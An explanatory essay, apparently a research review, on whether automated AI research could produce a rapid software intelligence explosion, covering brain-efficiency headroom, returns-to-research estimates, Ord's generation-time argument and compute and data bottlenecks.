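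Another explanation in the post is that the brain learns by imagining. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, learns a model of each game and practises inside it. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It fell far short on some of the others, scoring 100 on Private Eye, where the human score is about 70,000. Byrnes objected that imagined practice should count when comparing machines with people, because a person replaying a chess game in their head isn't taking in much else. Imagined practice does count towards training compute, since the machine has to calculate every imagined move.

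The brain's size probably also helps it learn from little data. It has around 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and larger models generally need less data to reach the same loss. A species with short lives and large brains has to learn this way, but training a very large model on little data is an inefficient use of computation.

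Developers have also had little reason to save data while new text was easy to get. According to the post, training on the same text four times works almost as well as having four times as much text. In one experiment, a model was first trained on artificial moving patterns and then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, which saved both data and compute. In another, a model wrote new documents based on related pairs in its training text. This gave up to 60% of the benefit of 20 times as much original text, but the writing took extra compute. According to the post, most future savings will probably be like this, with less data needed but more compute used.

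Byrnes's main reply was that no existing general learning algorithm could do what the brain does: spend 18 years on varied experience, practise driving for 30 hours, and then drive as well as a person. The post's author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving.

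The post concludes that training a human-level AI will probably take at least 1,000 times the compute budget of the best consumer graphics chip. Byrnes has guessed that one such chip would be enough, but he said his guess depends mainly on how much computing the brain does, and much less on how little data it needs. The data gap is therefore fairly weak evidence about how much further training compute could be reduced, and the lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP matters more.

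### Cannell's case that little remains

*Brain Efficiency* makes a physical version of the gradual-takeoff argument. If the brain is close to physical limits, an AI that matches it will have little room left to improve through a fast takeoff.

Much of the case is about energy. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and reliable operation takes more. Cannell estimates that a synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers, at about 0.1 electronvolts each, to multiply two numbers with 8-bit precision. That is 1.6×10^-15 joules per multiplication, or between 0.16 and 1.6 watts for 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second. Sending signals along the brain's wiring takes up to about another watt. Because the brain runs on roughly 10 watts, Cannell concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. Yudkowsky had estimated that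 the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

Cannell makes a similar argument about speed. People can recognise a complex image in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred sequential steps, so the brain's circuits must be close to the shortest possible. A superintelligence on ordinary hardware therefore couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate.

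*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's energy calculation. But even if Cannell is right, the calculation only limits how little energy each operation can use. The number of operations needed for learning depends on the algorithm, as it does for sorting. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* made the related point that a takeoff would begin with algorithms as capable as the brain's and doesn't depend on hardware that is equally efficient. Cannell also left out one kind of software, the methods people learn and invent, such as those for designing new AI algorithms.

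Cannell found signs that AI learned inefficiently, but none that the brain does. GPT-style models seemed to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person. Game-playing systems needed about as many real games as a professional plays in a career, but they learned less than a person does from each imagined move. If the first human-level AI still has these weaknesses, it will have room to become at least as efficient at learning as the brain.

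On software, Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that evolution has explored designs for learning for hundreds of millions of years and found similar solutions in distant branches of the animal kingdom. Human researchers then arrived at the same kind of solution, large neural networks. A design better by many orders of magnitude would have to be very different from all of these, very hard to find, and still suited to chips built for neural networks. In his view, intelligence requires predictable amounts of compute, and each further year of smooth progress makes a sudden jump less likely.

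Cannell uses video games as a supporting example. Every few years a new generation of hardware allowed new kinds of software, and programmers soon got nearly all the performance the hardware could deliver. No engineer today could run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari console.

Evolution is reasonable evidence for neural networks as a general approach, but neural networks can differ enormously in efficiency, as LSTMs and Transformers do. Cannell also mentions that in video games, new hardware partly resets the limit on what software can do. The same may happen if the first human-level AI is trained on a much larger cluster than any before it.

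Critics of Cannell also asked why a rat's brain wouldn't pass the same physical tests. If it does, passing them can't show that a brain is near the limit of intelligence, because human brains are far more capable. Cannell answered that a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with language as the important addition. That explains the difference between humans and rats without requiring much change in the underlying algorithm, but it doesn't rule out another addition as valuable as language.

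Cannell mainly argues against a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude, so his argument leaves open a lot of room for improvement that takes years to use up. Even then, it would help the case for a gradual takeoff, provided that AIs doing the research couldn't finish those years of work in a few months.

### Six to sixteen orders of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden think the brain is far from the limit of learning efficiency. They start with the gap of two to six orders of magnitude in efficiency between the first AI to automate AI research and a human lifetime of learning, then list ways to improve on human learning.

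| Improvement | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the brain's efficiency | 100x to 1,000,000x | Estimates of brain computation; an assumed run of 10^28 FLOP |
| Balancing the brain's size and experience | 10x to 100,000x | A formula for language models, extended to the brain |
| Spending more time on relevant learning | 3x to 10x | Hours in a day, then judgement |
| Learning from better material | 3x to 300x | Guess |
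| Escaping biological constraints | 3x to 100x | Guess |
| Going beyond the range of human ability | 3x to 10x | Rough calculation from IQ |
| Finding a better learning algorithm | 3x to 30x | Guess |
| Coordinating better | 3x to 10x | Guess |

Davidson and Houlden's total implies the low figure of 10x for balancing. Multiplying the low ends of the rows after the first gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 14. They thought the high end implausible and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the first row gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings.

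The largest of these items comes closest to a calculation, though none of them is a measurement of how far an AI training method can improve. By the Chinchilla rule, a network with as many connections as the brain should be trained on far more experience than one lifetime provides. A smaller network with more experience could reach the same loss with less computation. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped produce the estimates of algorithmic progress, calculated the reduction at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

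That calculation can't be taken literally, because a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude from 10^24 FLOP leaves only about 3×10^19. Karpathy's $73 run used roughly that much compute and produced a model nothing like a human researcher. The formula must therefore leave out something important, such as how much more a brain learns from each experience. The saving might still be real if the brain's learning has a similar trade-off between size and experience, but nobody has shown that it does.

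The figure for time is easier to check. It starts at 3x because people study for at most about eight hours a day, while a machine can study for 24. The rest of the range allows for the time an AI researcher spent learning unrelated subjects, such as poetry and history. The IQ figure comes from a rough estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning would add about 30 points. At that rate, adding 100 points would take about ten times as much computation.

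For the other items, Forethought gives reasons to expect a gain but little basis for estimating its size. For example, signals in the brain travel slowly, and a synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, whereas a training program can update a whole network at once. The brain also can't reuse the same learned weights in different places, as a Transformer does. But chips have constraints too, and evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and software to each other, which an AI confined to existing chips couldn't do.

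In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth 3x to 30x rather than 300x or 3,000,000x. The known laws of physics hardly rule out the larger numbers. Davidson agreed that this item was "especially ungrounded" and that the whole range should probably be wider. He had asked various people how large the gains might be and had others review the results. He maintained that the exercise was still somewhat informative, because it found several important ways to improve on the brain when it might have found none.

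Another reader found that the high end of the sum, originally given as 12 orders of magnitude, should have been 14. Davidson accepted the correction but kept the final figure at 10, so the published range now depends on a cut of four orders of magnitude that he and Houlden made by judgement. When he raised the limit to 16 orders of magnitude above the brain, the chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one rose from around 15% to about 25%. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed.

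History gives some reason to doubt the larger figures. Davidson and Houlden note that Epoch AI had found a gain of two orders of magnitude in three years for GPT-2-level models, and no examples of much larger gains. The reader who corrected the sum pointed out that transistor costs fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors had started much further behind what evolution had achieved.

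The same reader noticed that Epoch AI's figure measures savings at a fixed ability, while Forethought's range is for how much more able an AI could become with fixed training compute. Savings at a fixed ability reach a limit fairly soon, because no method could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 used to predict a single token. Gains in ability have no such obvious limit. Davidson accepted that this weakened the historical argument against a high limit. The difference also means that the brain can't be used to confirm the upper part of the range, because no known mind is that able.

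Forethought's earlier note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes a training run of 10^29 FLOP, five orders of magnitude above a human lifetime, and adds the same 4 to 10 from Davidson and Houlden, so its estimate is not independent support. It counts gains from better chips separately, at about two orders of magnitude with present technology and six near the Landauer limit, and a takeoff on existing chips would get none of these gains.

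Some room for improvement remains even if all the guesses are rejected. If the brain's compute is at the top of Carlsmith's range, a training run of 10^28 FLOP leaves 100x, and adjusting for the hours in a day multiplies that by 3, for a total of 300x, or about eight doublings. This is far less than a million, but far more than the factor of two to six available from better use of the chips. The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the training run. If the first human-level AI needed only 10^26 FLOP, the same reasoning would leave 3x, and the claim that its training was already well optimised would be roughly right.

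## Whether efficiency gains speed up the research that produces them

Headroom limits how far training efficiency can rise, but how fast it rises depends partly on who does the research. While people do it, a better training method barely changes the number of researchers. Once AI can do it, a better method can provide more researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. Progress then speeds up if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements, and slows down if it doesn't.

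### The standard model

Economists compare these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how new ideas raise productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to several kinds of software:

(dA/dt) / A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is efficiency, so the left side is the rate at which efficiency grows. R is the amount of research going on at a given moment, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

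The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on a problem makes the methods four times as efficient.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

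(dA/dt) / A = c′ · A^(λ − β)

where c′ is another constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. It slows down if r is below 1, and stays at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) in which each AI writes one research paper a month and the number of AIs doubles whenever efficiency does. The first doubling takes one AI two months and two papers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. The returns to research are about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

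When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the totals are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | 3 doublings (8x) | 10 doublings (about 1,000x) | 20 doublings (about 1,000,000x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.2 months | 53.5 months | 91 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.7 months | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
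| 2 | 0.71 | 2.2 months | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Headroom determines how many doublings are possible, and r determines whether each one comes faster than the last. If the training code behind the first human-level AI is so well optimised that only an eightfold gain remains, AI researchers would find all of it within about four months at any of these values of r. Heavily optimised code can therefore lead to a fast but small jump. With millionfold headroom, achieving the full gain would take less than four months if r were 2, but most of a century if r were 0.7.

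Setting λ to 1 exaggerates the effect of r in both directions. In the median case of a simulation by Davidson and Houlden, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast, because the researchers get in one another's way and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Ten doublings would then take 6.5 months if r were 2 and 15 months if r were 0.7. The dividing line is still at 1, but an r slightly below it adds much less time than it would if λ were 1.

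### Estimates of r

If research effort and efficiency have both grown exponentially for a long time, r is roughly the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. In image recognition, for instance, efficiency doubled about every nine months. If the number of researchers doubled every 12 months, r would be about 1.3. Erdil and colleagues also fitted statistical models that allow for random ups and downs, which gave these ranges:

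| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25–3.1 |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and those programs usually don't use neural networks. Computer vision is the field most like the training of modern AI, and its data are compatible with either accelerating or slowing progress. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish is about 0.8. Its record between 2013 and 2024 includes a noticeable jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and it is hard to know how often to expect such jumps.

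Eth and Davidson gave most weight to computer vision, and noted that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models. They also roughly estimated an r of about 4 for algorithms of all kinds, since the median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year. They advised particular caution about that figure. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware over its history, but that estimate counts some savings from manufacturing experience and larger factories as gains from research.

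The computer vision figure is for training, but the feedback loop depends on how much research AI systems can do once trained. By the Chinchilla rule, a method with four times the training efficiency could match an old model's performance with a model half the size, trained on half as much text. The smaller model needs half as much compute to run, so the fourfold gain in training efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers the laboratory can run. Alternatively, the laboratory could use the gain to train a more capable model, and a few better researchers may be worth more than many additional ones.

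Eth and Davidson thought that counting capability gains might double r, and that counting improvements made after pretraining might double it again, which gave them a range of about 1 to 4. They lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing, so the adjusted range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

For their simulation, Davidson and Houlden made a similar set of adjustments one at a time:

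| Adjustment | Effect | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | ×2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | ×1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | ×0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | ×9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easy gains run out before AI automates research | −0.5 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 corrects for scale dependence and comes from dividing OpenAI's estimate of image-recognition progress by Epoch AI's. The other adjustments rely more on judgement, and the final figure is close enough to 1 that changing one of them could move it across the threshold. Without the adjustment for capability, r would be about 0.6, and without the correction for larger hardware it would be about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden therefore used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

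### Why the estimates are fragile

The number of researchers in a field depends on how the field is defined. The computer vision count included everyone who had published a paper involving both computer vision and deep learning. A chess study could count only the people working on the best few programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts low. In the image-recognition example, r would be 0.7 if the number of relevant researchers doubled every six months and 2.7 if it doubled every two years. Headcounts also leave out computing power for experiments, which was growing at the same time.

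Erdil and colleagues say that any measure of research effort should, at minimum, predict progress better than an equation where effort has no effect (λ = 0). They found that often no available measure met this standard. Effort and efficiency may both have grown so smoothly that the data can't show how one affects the other, so the result doesn't mean that research is useless. But someone choosing a measure of effort has to rely largely on prior beliefs.

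The simple ratio of growth rates also assumes that both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth, a pattern that a sudden arrival of AI researchers would break. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research outside steady growth as future work. Agreement between forecasts adds little support, because several of them use the same few estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes its default r of 1.25 from the work of Erdil and colleagues. Eth, Davidson and Houlden took their starting points from the same work.

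Converting capability into a number of researchers raises a deeper problem. For the factor of two in their table, Davidson and Houlden drew on small machine learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model assumes enough weak researchers can replace a great one. The model therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers.

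The paper distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform. If the objection is right, running more copies of the same AI would help less than the standard model predicts, while a gain in capability might be worth more than any number of copies. A single r can't describe both kinds of progress. The objection weakens the usual case for acceleration, which relies on more copies, but it also means that a small remaining gain in training efficiency could matter a great deal if it let AI do a task that had been holding up the research.

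### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulated progress after a company develops AI that can automate AI research completely, with the company's compute held constant. For them, this means replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Besides the headroom of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, the simulation draws three inputs at random:

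| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Exponent for adding AI researchers in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The exponent plays the role of λ in the equation, and at 0.3 it produces the 1.23-fold gain from doubling the number of researchers.

The immediate speed-up is far below 900x because progress also needs experiments, and adding researchers doesn't increase output proportionally. A simple economic formula gave 15x, which is 2.8x from the larger number of researchers multiplied by 5.5x from their faster thinking. A survey of five AI researchers implied 10x or 28x, depending on how the interviewers worded the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8x, partly because weaker AI systems would probably have found some of the easy improvements already.

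They expressed the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both software and growing compute:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had recently supplied half of all AI progress. Fitting three years of total progress into one year on fixed hardware therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

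A value of r below 1 doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff, because much of the acceleration comes from the immediate speed-up. Eth and Davidson calculated that if the first doubling took three days and r were 0.9, software would double 30 times in the first year, which they equated with about five years of progress at today's pace. The second year would bring only about 1.5 years' worth. In a slower example, where the first doubling took a month and r was 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, perhaps similar to a year of progress now.

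### What happens if headroom is small

The simulation treats each order of magnitude of headroom as a year of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If headroom is under three orders of magnitude, software alone can't deliver three years of progress, whatever the other inputs are. If we reject all the guesses about improving on the brain, 300x of headroom remains, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which would be too little to allow the simulation's most likely result.

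The next table shows the results of Forethought's procedure for different amounts of headroom, with every other input at its median. A year of progress in the table equals eight software doublings, because Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all progress.

| Headroom | Progress in the first year, at the recent pace |
|---|---|
| 10x | 1.0 year, all of it within four months |
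| 1,000x | 2.4 years |
| 1,000,000x | 3.4 years |
| 10^11x | 4.4 years |

Extra headroom matters most when there is little of it. Raising headroom from 10x to 1,000x more than doubles the first year's progress, but raising it from 1,000,000x to 10^11x adds only one more year of progress. Forethought's procedure lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software, until r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress slows from then on.

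Small headroom would probably also mean a lower r from the start. Davidson and Houlden lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2 because they expected software to use up about three of its remaining ten orders of magnitude by 2030. If only four remained, the same reasoning would lower r to about 0.4, with one order of magnitude left. Of the last eight doublings, the first six would then take nine months and the seventh another year. This supports the argument for a gradual takeoff, since heavy optimisation would make the jump both smaller and slower. But the way r falls is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden think r could instead stay near its current value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

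They also acknowledge that the main simulation starts too abruptly. If full automation makes research many times faster, somewhat weaker systems will already have sped it up and used some of the headroom. In a version where the boost builds up over five years, the chance of making three years of progress in one year is 59%, about the same as in the main simulation, and the chance of making ten years of progress in one rises to 32%. This version starts earlier, with more headroom and a higher r. So the first AI to fully automate research could inherit well-optimised code, because much of the takeoff would already have happened.

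### Ord's objection to explosive growth

When r is above 1, the standard equation predicts that efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time. In the earlier example with r at 2, this happens after 3.4 months. Researchers who use such models don't expect efficiency to actually become infinite, since some limit would intervene, but they may still expect growth to follow the curve for a long way.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord departs from the standard model of this kind of growth mainly by treating the feedback as a series of steps. AI researchers have to find an improvement and build it into a new system, which has to start work before it can contribute to the next improvement. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. The standard equation leaves it out, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next.

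In the example with r at 2, the tenth doubling takes about 32 hours and the twentieth about one hour. If each turn of the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so efficiency can grow extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that growth can become infinite by a definite date only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total time has no limit, so growth doesn't become infinite by any date, however large each gain is.

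A minimum time for each turn of the loop hardly matters to a takeoff with little room for efficiency to improve. Suppose each turn doubles efficiency once and takes at least a week. In the example with r at 2, the first three doublings still take 2.2 months, and the first ten take 4.0 months instead of 3.3. Twenty doublings take 6.3 months instead of 3.4, because each doubling from the sixth on takes a full week.

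Ord finds it plausible that progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the loop, and settle into a much faster exponential when the loop couldn't get any shorter. Eventually it would level off near a ceiling. The fast exponential stage could still be dangerous. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress, at the old pace, every year.

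Ord also doubts that anyone could recognise an explosion from early measurements. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard equation might conclude that it would become infinite. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite. Measuring an r above 1 is therefore some evidence of a coming explosion, but it can't confirm one, because r may change later. (Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 under the same condition.) Small errors matter most near the threshold, where the estimates for AI software lie.

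*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about timing with a different model. When research is very fast, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly progress can build on itself, and rising difficulty can later end the acceleration. The threshold for an explosion depends on how the research feeds back into new systems and need not fall at any particular level of ability, so reaching human level would not be enough to start one.

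### Feedback beyond one company's software

Even if software improvements alone can't sustain acceleration, they might when combined with other kinds of feedback. *Recursive Criticality* finds that when organisations share improvements, the whole field can accelerate itself even if no single organisation could. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both technological and economic feedback, and finds that growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

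They ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In the simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as tasks were automated quickly enough. Six years is slower than the earlier examples, which took months, but a takeoff that drew on the wider economy could continue after a laboratory had used up most of the possible savings in its training code.

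## How experiments, training time and data limit the pace

A laboratory with fixed hardware might improve its training methods slowly, even with a lot of room for improvement and a million AI researchers. It has to test ideas on the same chips that run the researchers, and most improvements don't benefit those researchers until it trains a new model. It may also run short of training data.

### Experiments need compute

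Most ideas about training are of little use until someone tests them by training a model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. The strength of this objection depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, but perhaps only up to a point.

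Economists describe this kind of substitution with a formula such as

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is how easily one can replace the other. The equal weights are invented. In this table, compute stays fixed at 1 while the number of researchers grows:

| Researchers | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
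|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.00 |

If σ is 2, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, but if σ is 0.5, they can at most double the research effort, however many there are.

A cap of this kind exists whenever σ is below 1, but it rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At σ = 0.83, the cap is 32x. Suppose 300x of headroom remains, which would take about five years to use up at 3x a year. If later improvements were no harder to find, doubling the pace of research would cut that to 2.6 years, and speeding it up 32 times would cut it to about two months. So a shortage of compute could rule out endless acceleration and still allow a sudden jump.

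Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu made one estimate using the raw amount of research compute and another using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models.

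| Data used | σ for raw compute | σ for frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, so the right-hand column amounts to an estimate of about zero, which would mean extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The left-hand column mostly implies that extra researchers help even without extra experiments.

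The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper while frontier models became much larger. Companies bought far more compute per employee as its price fell, which looks like substituting compute for labour. But the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. That suggests they couldn't use labour instead.

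Adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate completely. That shouldn't have happened if only raw compute mattered, so it favours the frontier version. But the frontier version also has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run stayed the same for a decade. The raw-compute result is uncertain too. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, but one test gives 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold from 2.58.

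If σ is below 1, research on a fixed number of chips can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

AI researchers might still get around the shortage by learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones. A company whose research compute is a third of its training compute can't run even one full-size experiment. If experiments at a thousandth of that size predict the full-size results, it can run 333 of them. An AI that could predict reliably from still smaller runs would allow more useful experiments on the same chips.

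A shortage of experiments slows research but doesn't change how efficient the best method is. The exception is scale-dependent methods, which a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might never discover or be able to use. In their case, the shortage also lowers the maximum efficiency the laboratory can reach.

### The case for running the experiment

Anson Ho and Whitfill (2025) returned to the question in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a piece for Epoch AI. They considered the middle case, where σ is exactly 1. In that case, extra researchers always help, but less than they would if compute grew too. OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If so, doubling the researchers alone raises research effort by only 26%, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for AI software all fall by two thirds, to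 below 1.

But Ho and Whitfill don't consider the matter settled, because they doubt both the data and the equation. Counts of language-model papers leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in Transformers, which owe a lot to computer vision. Economists designed the growth equation for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but the research workforce might grow a thousandfold. The equation also implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

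They therefore want experiments that give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, and how much of past progress came from data. They call these experiments the best next step, but doubt that they will resolve the debate, partly because only a few companies have enough compute to test ideas at frontier scale.

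A trial with human researchers would also measure σ only near today's ratio of people to chips. An intelligence explosion would move that ratio far outside the trial's range, so an experiment with large numbers of AI agents would be more informative.

### Training the next model

Some improvements help at once. Faster code can speed up the AI researchers already at work, and a short period of further training can teach an existing model new skills. But a better pretraining method gives a laboratory better AI researchers only after it has trained a new model. If each run takes three months and the runs happen one after another, the laboratory can train at most four generations a year.

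The laboratory can also use efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. Suppose its AI researchers find a fourfold gain during each run. If it keeps to three-month runs, each model has four times the effective compute of the last. It could instead halve the length of each run and still double the effective compute:

| Generation | Three-month runs: month finished | Effective compute | Shorter runs: month finished | Effective compute |
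|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1x | 3 | 1x |
| 2 | 6 | 4x | 4.5 | 2x |
| 3 | 9 | 16x | 5.3 | 4x |
| 4 | 12 | 64x | 5.6 | 8x |

If each training run were shorter than the last, the seventh generation would reach 64x before the end of the sixth month. But by then the laboratory would have needed a 4,096-fold gain in efficiency, compared with 64-fold on the slower schedule, and its researchers would have had to find the last fourfold gain in under three days. Shortening the runs to avoid the delay works best when there is plenty of room for efficiency gains and research is very fast.

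Short runs would still help if training efficiency could improve by only another 64x. The researchers would find all of that improvement in just over five months. The laboratory could then spend three months training one model with the best method, finishing in month eight instead of month twelve. Retraining therefore delays the gains but doesn't reduce how large they can eventually be.

Training runs can't become arbitrarily short, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. Experiments, training and running AI researchers also compete for the same hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats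 them as separate uses of compute, any of which could become the bottleneck. A laboratory that put all its chips into training would have none left to run AI researchers until training finished.

Companies may already be choosing smaller models so that they can train them more often. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast debate with host Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt put the price of a million output tokens at roughly $30 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $50 for Anthropic's Mythos, a small increase given several years of growth in computing power. Greenblatt thinks the increase was small partly because companies accept a somewhat weaker model in return for faster cycles of training and learning.

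Smaller runs would also ease the shortage of experiments, because a lab could run more tests at the scale that matters. Greenblatt thinks AI researchers are most likely to struggle with decisions about very large runs, since they get only a few tries. Shrinking the runs would give them more practice, though it would use some extra compute.

### Running out of human examples

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data won't matter much once AI can do AI research, because better algorithms can reduce the amount of data a model needs and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. Forethought is more concerned about the data's quality and coverage than its quantity.

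So far, developers have improved the quality of training data mostly by collecting what people already know. They filter out bad text and pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best experts, people can't provide better examples. AI would have to make them itself, by thinking for a long time about each one or by building difficult tasks with answers that a program can check. Forethought expects this to be possible but slower. It adds that training data is already close to the level of top experts in many areas, and that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the lack of better human examples probably has only a small effect.

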